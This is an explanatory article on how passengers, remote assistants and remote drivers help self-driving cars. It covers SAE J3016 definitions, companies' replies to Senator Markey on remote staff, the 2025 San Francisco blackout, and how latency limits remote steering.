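# Human help for self-driving cars: advice and supervision from passengers and remote staff

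## Who does what when a person helps a self-driving car

A self-driving car can drive itself with nobody at the wheel, within limits that its developer sets. Such cars already carry paying passengers, and self-driving trucks carry freight, but people still help them. Staff in an operations centre answer a car's request for information or suggest a path. At some companies, they can also drive the car remotely at low speed. Passengers ask for a stop or mention something they have seen. Supervisors, in the driver's seat or at a screen, watch the driving and step in when it goes wrong.

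In a standard example, a driverless taxi stops behind a double-parked van on a city street because the only way past crosses a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard vocabulary, used this case to distinguish two kinds of help in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). In both, the car signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. In remote assistance, that person sends instructions and the car makes the pass on its own. In remote driving, the person looks through the car's cameras and uses a joystick linked wirelessly to the steering and brakes.

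Two other people could help in the same street. A passenger might give advice by mentioning that the van's driver has just gone into a restaurant, or by asking to get out there. A supervisor might also be watching, even though the car has sent no request, and would brake if the car pulled out by itself while a bus was coming the other way. Engineers call taking direct control in this way a takeover.

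### The basic terms

Most writers on the subject take their definitions from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known by its number, J3016. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. The task has six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, recognising what is there and preparing a response
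- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

Choosing the destination, waypoints and departure time is not part of the driving task. A passenger who changes the address is therefore not driving, and neither is a dispatcher who sends the car to another part of town.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this entire task on a sustained basis. The word "sustained" excludes emergency braking and similar functions, which act only briefly and don't change the driver's role.

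Every ADS now in service has an operational design domain, the conditions for which its developer designed it, such as certain roads, weather, hours or speeds. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A car can get stuck inside its domain as well as at its edge, for example when it meets unannounced roadworks on a street it normally handles.

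When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may leave the traffic lanes to do this, or it may stop where it is. The condition only has to be less risky than continuing to drive, so a car stopped in a fast lane may still be in danger.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while a human driver supervises it throughout and does any watching and responding that it doesn't. Wendling placed Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at this level in 2021. At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain. It also handles the fallback, which is the response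 to a failure or to reaching the end of the domain, so a person in the car is a passenger and may sleep. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when the system issues a request.

These levels describe the roles the designer assigned, even if people act differently. A driver who stops watching a Level 2 system is still the driver. The system needs the driver's attention to work as designed, so inattention is a fault in the system. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition even if nobody responds.

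Wendling tied remote help to the levels more strictly than the standard does. She classed a driverless car that needs remote driving to get round the van as Level 3, and one that needs only instructions as Level 4. Yet the standard's examples include a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself at the roadside after a failure, and that a remote driver then brings back to its yard. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to stop safely without depending on a person, but a person may drive it away afterwards.

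### Three questions that sort the kinds of help

The terms vary. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, reviewed the terminology for a group of German research institutes and companies. They found that some authors use "remote management" for a family of activities that includes remote driving, while others use it for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatch. "Remote intervention" also has more than one meaning. One proposal in their review applies it to commands that override the ADS, for instance to stop or deactivate the car. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains that under European Union law a "remote intervention operator" is a person who "shall not drive", and the ADS keeps the dynamic driving task. It is therefore safer to identify who does what by asking three questions about the exchange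 itself than by relying on the terms.

Remote assistance, which SAE International calls "event-driven", usually starts when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage and sends a request. Shi and colleagues also include cases in which the assistant notices a need first, such as a defect that calls for shutting the car down. Remote driving can also begin with either the ADS or the human, and can last a whole trip. Passengers and supervisors normally speak up unprompted. This distinguishes supervision from answering requests, even when the same employee does both.

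That line is sharper in British usage. BSI (2023), the vocabulary of the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance and classes such an intervention from beyond line of sight as remote driving. Under these definitions, a distant supervisor who brakes for the bus becomes a remote driver. SAE International also separates the roles but allows one person to switch between them during a trip.

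A person can send the car a fact, a permission, a path or a direct command, and with each step the person does more of the work and the software less. A fact might be that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and a permission might approve a pass that the car has already planned. A path tells the car where to go, for instance along a line around the roadworks, while a command tells it how to steer or brake at this instant. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists finer grades within remote assistance, from modifying what the car perceives, through joint path planning and waypoints, to a full trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Some inputs also go out of date faster than others, since a steering angle may be right for only a fraction of a second while a fact about an empty bag stays true for longer.

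In remote assistance, the ADS normally makes the final decision. German law requires this for Level 4 cars. The remote "technical supervisor" may release or suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must check it and refuse if it would endanger someone. A remote driver, by contrast, may overrule the ADS on steering and speed. In what Hans and Walter describe as shared control, however, onboard software checks the remote driver's commands against goals such as collision avoidance and changes those that fail.

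When a person in the car asks to turn the automation off, a Level 2 system disengages at once, but a Level 4 ADS may delay. If the Level 4 ADS does disengage, it first reaches a minimal risk condition or waits until a driver is performing the driving task.

| Kind of help | Who starts it | What the person sends | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Usually the car, by a request | A fact, a permission or a path | The ADS |
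| Remote driving | The car or the remote driver | Steering, braking and acceleration commands | The remote driver, within any safety limits on board |
| Passenger advice | Usually the passenger | A fact, a wish or a request to stop | The ADS |
| Intervention by a supervisor | The supervisor | Braking or steering, or a command to stop | The supervisor |

J3016 has no entry for passenger advice, and it defines a passenger as a user with "no role in the operation" of the vehicle. The closest it comes is a note about people who merely create conditions that the ADS senses or receives, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. SAE International does not count that officer as a remote driver. A passenger's remark about the van is much like the officer's announcement, provided the car can use it. J3016 also uses "supervise" more narrowly than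 the table does, applying it only to drivers who use Level 1 and Level 2 features. The table includes people who watch a Level 4 car, on board or remotely, because they too may act without a request.

### Two tools on the border

Some tools do not fit neatly into one row. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the truck developer Aurora. In its reply, the robotaxi company Waymo described a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

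The employee's prompt starts the car moving and in effect sends it a slow speed and a steering angle. Judged by content alone, this is close to remote driving, which J3016 defines as performing "part or all" of the dynamic driving task in real time. Waymo nevertheless states that it has never used remote driving and that its ADS can refuse advice. Waymo does not specify in its letter whether the ADS keeps watching for obstacles while the car is creeping and would brake for one.

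Whether a remote employee counts as a driver depends on who watches for obstacles, as an example in J3016 shows. A person stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key while a Level 2 feature parks it. If a dog gets in the way, the person releases the button and the car stops. SAE International classes this person as a remote driver because she watches for obstacles, although she never touches the steering. An employee who prompts a taxi to creep forward and must watch for the dog has the same role. If the automated driving system (ADS) watches for the dog and stops by itself, the prompt is more like a request for a manoeuvre.

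Shi and colleagues reach a similar result by tracing where the input enters the car's software. They divide the software into three stages. Sense builds a picture of the surroundings, Plan chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed, and Act turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Input that the car uses only in Sense or Plan is assistance, while input that goes to the controllers or actuators in Act is driving. Sending a fixed angle straight to the steering controller would therefore be driving, but sending the same angle to the planner as a proposal to check would be assistance. Tesla, which lets staff drive its cars at low speed, lists a short forward or backward "nudge" separately among its discrete commands, so it is similarly unclear whether a nudge is driving or assistance.

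J3016 gives drawing a path for the car as an example of remote assistance: a car cannot get past roadworks, a distant person provides a new pathway, and the car follows it and completes its trip. But planning manoeuvres is one of the six parts of the dynamic driving task. Read literally, whoever draws the path seems to have performed part of the task, and whether such advice is driving is disputed. SAE International avoids concluding that the person performed part of the task by stipulating that the ADS performs all of it even while a person assists, and that the ADS may receive "revised goals and/or tasks". The stipulation is reasonable as long as the car still chooses its speed, looks for obstacles and can decline the path, as Waymo, Zoox and Motional all say theirs can.

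A human assistant may give the automated driving system (ADS) a path it would not have taken by itself. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the assistant marks an area as drivable although the car has detected an object in it. The car may then disregard the object, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable there. Shi and colleagues still call this assistance, but they require the assistant to monitor the car continuously until it has left the area. The ADS still formally makes the final decision, but much of the safety depends on the person.

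If the car proposes a path on a remote person's screen and the person follows it by hand, the person is driving remotely, even though the car planned the path. A remote assistant, by contrast, could turn a steering wheel only to show which way she would go around an object, and the car could use this as information without its own wheels moving. An observer in the control room might see the same gestures in both cases, so a useful description of any such tool has to state who watches for obstacles and what the car does with a command it detects as unsafe.

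### The same car, left alone

The question for all of these arrangements is when human input improves safety or progress, and when it harms them, compared with the same car driving without help.

Safety and progress can conflict. Behind the double-parked van, a Level 4 car without help would wait, perhaps for a minute or perhaps for an hour. Permission to pass saves that time but puts the car in front of oncoming traffic. On a fast road, staying stopped in the lane is the risk, and a person who gets the car onto the shoulder improves both safety and progress. The help itself may also cause the stop. Hans and Walter argue that remote assistance works only from a standstill, so the car must first halt and may disturb traffic, whereas a remote driver can take over while the car is moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. The claim is also too broad, since Waymo reports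 that its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed.

Waymo also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests for help before an answer arrives. If that is right, most of those cars would have continued anyway, and counting requests followed by completed trips would greatly exaggerate what the staff contribute.

The comparison is different for a Level 2 car because the car is designed to be supervised. The system needs an attentive driver, and the value of supervision lies in the errors that driver catches. The value of an individual takeover is harder to judge. If the driver brakes and a bus goes by, anyone assessing the takeover has to estimate what the car would have done in the next second.

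## How a car asks for remote advice and what it does with the answer

Remote assistance is usually a short exchange. The automated driving system (ADS) sends a request, a person in an operations centre looks at the scene and replies, and the ADS decides what to do with the reply. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the robotaxi company's public explanation of its system, compares this to phoning a friend. Letters that Aurora (2026) and other developers sent to Senator Markey in 2026 describe many of the steps in more detail, though these are the companies' own accounts of their systems.

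### One request from start to finish

Suppose construction equipment blocks a driverless car's lane, and a road crew has sprayed temporary lines leading onto the shoulder. The car detects the lines but does not normally drive on the shoulder, so it sends data from its cameras and other sensors to a remote assistant and asks for confirmation. The assistant reviews the data and replies that the car may proceed. The car then follows the lines around the site by itself. Darcyne Foldenauer, who directs an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), gave this example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

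A car can ask for advice only if it detects that something is unusual. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent requests might make a fleet expensive to run but are not a safety problem. He worried instead about a car that should send a request but drives on because it has misread the situation without detecting the error. A remote assistant who only answers requests won't know that such a car needs help.

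Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, dealt with this by adding a second role. In their design a fleet manager keeps an eye on all the vehicles, and can ask a remote operator to examine one that behaves oddly even though it has reported nothing. The rest of their design is a diagram of the states a vehicle passes through. Normally it drives with nobody watching. If it cannot go on, it stops in a minimal risk condition and automatically sends a request. The operator connects and has three options:

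- If the reason for the stop has gone, the operator clears the car to continue on the path it has calculated.
- If something still blocks the way, the operator enters an alternative manoeuvre.
- If neither is possible, for instance after a crash or a technical defect, the operator switches the ADS off and a field operator goes to the vehicle.

Once the car is moving again, the operator can watch for a while or end the connection. Wolf and colleagues built the diagram from published work and from meetings with specialists in remote operation, shuttle manufacture and mobile networks. They note that it still needs to be validated in road tests, and that developers must decide when a car should request help and how fast a person must respond.

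In that diagram, a car always stops before it receives a new manoeuvre. Motional's practice is similar. According to its letter, the car comes to a safe stop and then asks for help, and most interactions happen at a standstill or at very low speed. Waymo's cars often keep driving. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS continues to perform the dynamic driving task and make its own decisions while a request is open.

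At Waymo, software then matches the request with a free agent certified for that type of request, and each agent's account opens only the tools she is qualified to use. The easiest tasks are checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more experienced team handles collisions and dealings with the police. Tesla's staff also cannot connect to a car whenever they like, because software assigns them cars from a queue of help requests.

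The information remote assistants receive varies by company. Zoox's letter states that its staff, whom the company calls tacticians, can see and hear what the ADS detects and see what it plans to do. A Motional car sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Motional's assistants have access only to the exterior cameras and sensors, with no picture or sound from the cabin.

Waymo says advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, including transmission in both directions and the time the agent spends reading, thinking and typing. Markey also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not give it.

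The street may have changed by the time the answer arrives. In a recorded example cited in Waymo's letter, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. When the road clears, the car reverses to make room, the assistant suggests merging back into the road, and the car does so. At May Mobility, a shuttle and robotaxi developer, the ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and the system also blocks expired commands. Checks like these are well suited to hazards the sensors can detect, such as the cyclist. They offer less protection when an assistant has misread a sign or a traffic rule, because the road ahead may be clear and give the car no reason to reject the advice.

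### When no answer comes

Most developers describe how a car stays safe without a reply or a connection, though May Mobility treats its fallback plans as confidential. Aurora requires that an unanswered request not affect the truck's safety. The truck would instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If a Motional car loses its connection during an exchange, it moves to a safe position or stays in one. A Waymo car that loses contact can drive on until it finds an appropriate place to pull over.

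These designs protect the vehicle and the people near it, but they do less for the traffic behind. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the reply. This caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

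Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff or others had to move the car manually in at most 63 cases. The total also includes waits behind other vehicles, busy merges and other ordinary delays, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for advice. Waymo did not report how long the stops lasted, although the commission had asked.

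Some requests may make a Waymo car wait for an answer, while others do not. That would explain how a car could wait at a dark junction even though Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. When a car detects a collision, for example, it alerts staff so that they can confirm it, but it pulls over whether or not they do. At a dark signal, the car might wait for confirmation. Remote staff become a bottleneck only for requests that make the car wait, and a blackout makes many cars send the same request at once.

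Waymo has responded by adding an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the same context, so fewer of them need to request advice.

Some situations end only when a person gets into the car. In California, emergency workers disengaged and moved two Waymo cars during the blackout. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer in Austin took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car. He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to disengage the ADS and drive to a nearby parking garage. According to Waymo, the whole episode took less than three minutes.

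### What the assistant can send

The simplest message is an answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a car may cross a junction where the lights are out. The remote assistant can answer quickly because there is only one point to judge. The software has to do everything else, including working out which question to ask, and an assistant who can only answer "yes" or "no" can't warn the car about something the question did not mention.

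An assistant can also approve the car's own plan. May Mobility uses approvals when a manoeuvre would take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Approving a plan takes more judgement than supplying a single fact, because the assistant must consider the whole manoeuvre and the traffic the car will meet. Approval only helps if the software has already found a workable plan.

The usual reference for messages with more content is *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), a review from the Technical University of Munich. It sorts published designs by the part of the driving software that the human supports or replaces, and divides remote assistance into interactive path planning, waypoint guidance and perception modification.

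**Choosing among plans.** In interactive path planning, the car offers several paths and the remote assistant picks one. The software first makes a grid map of the surroundings and grows a tree of possible paths through the free space. A clustering algorithm then groups similar paths and keeps the best of each group, for example the smoothest. The assistant sees these paths drawn over the camera image. The software refines the chosen path so that it stays clear of obstacles and the car can physically drive it, and the car follows it.

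The assistant makes only one decision and doesn't have to draw a path, which keeps her workload down. But the car's perception, planning and path-following all have to work, and she can choose only from the paths the planner has found. The algorithm that Majstorović and colleagues describe also favours paths that do not cross lane markings, which is a drawback when the only way past a double-parked van is across the line.

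In waypoint guidance, the remote assistant clicks a series of points on a map or camera image, for instance along a gap beside roadworks. Software joins the points into a path, and the car plans its own speed and exact course along it. The car may deviate from the points if its sensors detect something in the way. In one variant, the points define a corridor and the car plans its own path within it. In another, the assistant drives a simulated car through a virtual copy of the street, and the real car follows the points recorded from that drive.

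The assistant takes over the decision and the choice of path, so she has to understand the space around the car well enough to know where the car fits. The car still needs working perception to avoid obstacles. Majstorović and colleagues judge this approach robust against network delay, but expect it to cause stop-and-go driving because the assistant can do little to adjust the car's motion once it starts. Hans and Walter point out that such advice can resolve a local problem but can hardly guide a truck through several miles of missing lane markings.

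**Correcting what the car has detected.** Sometimes the planner works but the perception software reports an obstacle that is not there, or one that does not matter, such as an empty bag. In perception modification, the car sends the remote assistant its list of detected objects and its grid map. The assistant views them in 3D with the video overlaid, draws a polygon around the doubtful object and marks the area as free or blocked. If this opens the route, the car continues on a path it plans itself.

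Majstorović and colleagues assume that this is less work than the other types because the assistant plans nothing, but they cite no measurement of the workload. Shi and colleagues require continuous monitoring after such a correction because a mistake in this small message may have large consequences.

In trajectory guidance, the operator sets the speed as well as the path. Hans and Walter also list this under remote assistance, but Majstorović and colleagues group it with remote driving. An early design shows why. The operator sent trajectory segments several metres long, and the car followed each one and stopped at the end unless another had arrived. The car did no perceiving or planning of its own, whereas a car given waypoints looks for obstacles and replans.

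Zoox has shown both waypoint guidance and perception modification on the streets of San Francisco, in a video that the survey cites. The best type of message depends on what has failed. Waypoints can guide a car past a shadow it has mistaken for an object, but relabeling the shadow is faster. Relabeling doesn't help when the car's planner can't find a route.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

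All six developers in the table describe remote assistance in which the ADS makes the final decision. Tesla, the seventh company to reply, also allows remote driving as a last resort.

| Company | How an exchange starts | What staff can send | What the ADS does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The ADS sends a request, sometimes while driving on | Information or advice, including a suggested path | Uses, delays or rejects it |
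| Zoox | The ADS sends a request; staff also monitor the fleet | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | Decides whether and how to carry it out |
| Motional | The car usually stops, then sends its plan | Approval or an alternative path | Checks again at the moment of execution |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes a choice outside its approved behaviour | Approval or a suggestion | Accepts, adjusts, delays or rejects it |
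| Nuro | The vehicle meets an uncertain or unusual situation | "Limited, structured input" | Overrides input that could create a risk |
| Aurora | The truck sends a request, for instance at an unusual road closure | Information or advice | Acts only if it finds a safe way to do so |

The clearest difference between Waymo and Zoox is in how they monitor their cars. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's head of operations rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because Waymo's assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle. Zoox's tacticians do monitor the robotaxis, but the company says they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. A Zoox employee might notice the confused car that worried Koopman, but Zoox does not explain in its letter what the employee could do if the car had not sent a request.

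Motional objects to the term "remote assistance operator" and calls its service Remote Vehicle Assistance, but the service it describes is remote assistance in the ordinary sense. In one of its examples, traffic has blocked the lane in a pick-up zone. The car could wait, or the assistant could suggest two consecutive lane changes to reach the outer lane. In limited cases, such as an emergency scene, Motional also lets an assistant direct the car to move or to stop safely, which is closer to a command than to an approval. Nuro's letter is the least specific of the six and gives no example of the input its staff provide.

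Markey also asked how often cars use remote assistance and how often human input changes the driving plan. None of the six companies gave a rate. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially, but withheld the figures as trade secrets. Aurora said the frequency varies, and May Mobility argued that the numbers would not be comparable between companies and could mislead.

Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles, and that the share had fallen to about 6% by March 2026. It attributes the drop to improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

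The fall shows that the mix of requests changed, but the total number could have fallen or risen. Imagine that 900 of 1,000 requests in 2022 concerned static obstacles and 100 concerned other things. If the other requests stayed at 100, obstacle requests would have to drop to about 6 to make up 6% of the new total of 106. But the share would also be 6% if there were still 900 obstacle requests and the total had grown to 15,000. Motional's explanation makes it more likely that obstacle requests fell, since a car that can drive around a parked lorry has less reason to ask about it. The number of requests per mile on comparable roads would show whether Motional's cars need less help overall.

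### The industry guideline and the audit of Waymo

Several of the letters cite SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The 25-page document divides the process into collecting data from the vehicle, defining what triggers a request, and responding. It also gives examples of triggers and useful data, suggests training topics, and distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Under the guideline, a remote assistant has no safety-critical task. AutoVision News reports that assistants are not expected to spot dangers and intervene, and that the vehicle remains fully responsible for driving safely.

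SAE International defines a trigger as a condition that exceeds what the automated driving system is designed to handle. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed. A count of Waymo's requests would therefore include many that SAE's definition excludes, and comparing it with another company's count would be misleading.

The developers who use the guideline also wrote it. SAE Update (2024), SAE's member magazine, reports that the AVSC publishes a best practice only when all its member companies agree, and Aurora says that it led the effort to define remote assistance. Requiring unanimous agreement helps to settle a shared vocabulary, but it also lets any member block requirements it would find hard to meet. In August 2026 the consortium added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers the training,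 qualification and assessment of assistants. ISO (2025) published a formal international standard with performance requirements and test procedures, but for a narrower field, remote support for low-speed automated driving.

Waymo had the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD check its programme against the 2023 guideline. According to Waymo (2025), TÜV SÜD reviewed its training and how staff applied its procedures, and spent several days observing operations on site. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the guideline. According to Waymo's letter, the audit also covered cybersecurity and considered whether the staff's work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. The letter mentions a visit to one facility, while Waymo runs four, two of them in the Philippines.

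Waymo's two accounts of the audit give no results on whether assistants answered correctly, how long cars waited for answers, or how reliably the cars rejected unsafe suggestions. The audit supports Waymo's claim that it has sound procedures and follows them, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, because a company could follow the guideline and still send slow or mistaken answers. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, a month before the blackout in San Francisco, so the audit could not have covered how the programme handled that surge of requests.

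## Remote driving and the effect of delay

When a stationary car is waiting for advice, a slow answer mostly just prolongs the wait, but a remotely driven car keeps moving on the last command it received. The driver sees video that is a fraction of a second old, and the car responds another fraction of a second after she turns the wheel. Together, these delays limit how fast and how precisely anyone can drive remotely.

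### The control loop

Suppose a remote driver is steering a car slowly past a parked lorry. A camera on the car films the street, and software compresses the images and sends them over a mobile network. A computer in the operations centre unpacks them and shows them on a screen. The driver sees the gap beside the lorry, decides to go left and turns her steering wheel. Her computer reads the steering wheel's position and sends it back over the network. Software in the car converts the position into an instruction for the steering motor, the motor turns the car's wheels, and the camera films the result. The car sends new images, and the driver's computer sends new commands, many times a second.

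Engineers measure the delay in remote driving in two parts. Glass-to-glass latency is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the driver's screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time between the driver's steering wheel moving and the car's steering wheel moving. Their sum is the end-to-end latency, which excludes the driver's reaction time.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both parts of the delay on a research car at the University of Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to the remote driver's steering wheel and the car's, and used GPS to synchronise the clocks of the two small computers that recorded the movements. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the driver's screen detected when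 the light appeared there. Over a commercial 5G network, the total delay averaged 499 milliseconds (ms), with 193 ms for the picture and 306 ms for the command.

| Stage | Time | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 ms | What remained after subtracting the other stages |
| Video processing in the car | 39 ms | Interval between images plus measured processing time |
| Network, car to driver | 15 ms | Calculated from image size and data rate |
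| Video processing at the driver's station | about 10 ms | Measured |
| Screen | 8 ms | Average wait for a screen that refreshes 60 times a second |
| Reading the driver's steering wheel | 5 ms | Estimated from the wheel's data signals |
| Command processing at the driver's station | 10 ms | Length of one software cycle |
| Network, driver to car | 10 ms | Measured |
| Command processing in the car | 10 ms | Length of one software cycle |
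| Steering controller and mechanism | about 270 ms | What remained after subtracting the other stages |

The camera and the steering accounted for about 390 ms of the total, and the network for only about 25 ms. The median loop time was similar on 5G (498 ms) and 4G (516 ms), which Provost and colleagues expected because the local 5G service still shared its core network with 4G. The driver's station was in a building near the car, so the tests did not include the extra network delay that an operations centre hundreds of miles away would add.

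The total delay is more reliable than the breakdown. The researchers could not time the camera or the steering directly, so any error in the other stages carries over into those two figures. Their network figure for the video is only the time needed to transmit an average image at the observed data rate. If the data took longer to arrive, the camera was faster than the table shows.

In earlier tests, described in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025), the same team measured much longer delays, with medians between 768 and 931 ms for the command alone. Those tests used magnets that triggered a sensor at one fixed point of the wheel's rotation. In 2026 the team explained that any jerkiness in the car's steering could make the magnet pass that point late, so the newer figures are probably more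 accurate.

Unlike the 2026 tests, the 2025 tests included a moving car. On 5G, the median command delay was 931 ms when the car was parked and 768 ms when it was moving at about 10 km/h. The team attributed the difference to the tyres, which are harder to turn when the car is stationary. The 500 ms loop delay measured in 2026 may therefore be longer than the delay when that car is moving.

A published "latency" can refer to several intervals. One-way latency covers a single trip between car and person, and round-trip latency covers a trip in each direction. End-to-end latency also includes delays from the camera, screen, processing and steering. Response time, which matters most in remote assistance, runs from the car's request to the arrival of an answer, including the wait for a free assistant and the time the assistant spends thinking. On the Luxembourg car, the two network trips took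 about 25 ms and the whole loop about 500 ms, so quoting only the network figure would have understated the driver's delay by a factor of about 20.

### How far the car travels during the delay

At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 m in 300 ms and 2.2 m in 500 ms. At 30 mph, it covers about 4.0 m and 6.7 m in the same times.

With the Luxembourg car's delays, a remote driver at 30 mph would see the car about 2.6 m behind its true position. After she reacted, the car would travel another 4.1 m before it began to respond. If a child stepped into the road and the driver needed one second to react, a person in the driver's seat would travel about 13 m before the car began to slow, and the remote driver about 20 m. Both would then need the same distance to stop. This is only an illustration, because the researchers timed the steering and a car's brakes may respond faster.

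### Why delay makes steering unstable

In an ordinary car, the driver feels the car begin to turn almost as soon as she moves the wheel, and she stops turning the wheel when the response is right. A remote driver sees the effect of her steering only after the round-trip delay. Provost and colleagues take 100 degrees a second as a typical steering rate during a manoeuvre. At that rate, with a 500 ms delay, she has turned the wheel 50 degrees before she sees any effect. If she was waiting for the car to respond, she has probably turned too far. She then steers back, again sees no effect for half a second, and overcorrects in the other direction.

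A simple model shows when these swings die out and when they grow. Let *x* be the car's sideways distance from the line it should follow, and suppose the driver moves the car back at a speed proportional to the distance she sees. If the total delay is *τ* seconds, then

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

where *k* is the strength of her correction. The result depends on the product *kτ*:

- Up to about 0.37 (1/e), the car returns to the line smoothly.
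- Between 0.37 and about 1.57 (π/2), it swings past the line, but each swing is smaller than the last.
- Above 1.57, the swings grow.

If *k* is 2 per second, for example, a driver who is half a metre off the line moves back at 1 m per second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, *kτ* is 0.2 and the car returns smoothly. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, *kτ* is 1.0 and the car overshoots. At 0.8 seconds, *kτ* is 1.6 and the driver loses control. To return smoothly with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the driver has to reduce *k* to about 0.7, which means correcting about a third as hard. A real car is harder to control than the model, because steering changes the car's direction first and its position only afterwards. The driver's reaction time also adds to *τ*.

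Many people respond to a long delay by making a small movement and waiting to see the result before making the next. This avoids swings from overcorrection but produces stop-and-go driving. A driver who moves a car 3 m in steps of 30 cm waits ten times, each time for at least as long as the delay. This may be acceptable for a car stuck in an alley, but in traffic it is a hazard to the drivers behind.

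A driver can learn to allow for a steady delay by starting each turn early. If the delay keeps changing between 300 and 800 ms, the same early turn comes sometimes too soon and sometimes too late. Provost and colleagues argue that consistent timing often matters more than a small difference in the median delay. When their car was parked, a command took slightly longer over 5G than over Wi-Fi, but the delay varied less. The middle half of the results spanned 105 ms on 5G and 198 ms on Wi-Fi. They measured only the delay, not whether anyone drove better on the steadier connection. A system can also make the delay steadier by holding back data that arrives early, but this increases the average delay.

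### Where the 300 ms limit comes from

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a summary by Senator Edward J. Markey's office of the companies' replies to him, cites research suggesting that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The research cited is Neumeier and colleagues' *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* (2019).

Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove worse at a delay of about 300 ms and became less confident in remote driving during the study. This does not show that such a delay is dangerous, because a person can drive less precisely in a simulator without being likely to crash on a road. Variable delay did not consistently make the participants' driving worse, so claims about its effect also call for caution.

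The Senate report discusses the 300 ms figure alongside the companies' one-way latencies but does not say which part of the loop the figure covers. A company with a one-way latency of 150 ms has a round trip of about 300 ms, plus any delay from the camera, screen and steering. If such a company offered remote driving, its drivers could face a much longer delay than its published figure.

Other cited limits have weaker links to cars. The two Luxembourg papers mention 100, 170, 300, 400 and 500 ms, all taken from earlier work. The claim that performance starts to suffer at 100 ms and becomes unacceptable at 500 ms comes from a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games. The recommended maximum of 170 ms comes from a 2007 review of remotely controlled robots. The 300 ms figure also appears in a 2024 review of remote driving, which calls longer delays challenging. The 400 ms figure comes from a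 2019 study of mobile networks.

A limit in milliseconds is also of little use without a speed, because in 500 ms a car travels 45 cm at 2 mph and 6.7 m at 30 mph. In the 2025 tests, Provost and colleagues had their car driven remotely around a 100 m loop at about 10 km/h, although its steering delay was above all of these limits. Slow driving in an empty car park is therefore possible with a delay that would be unacceptable in traffic.

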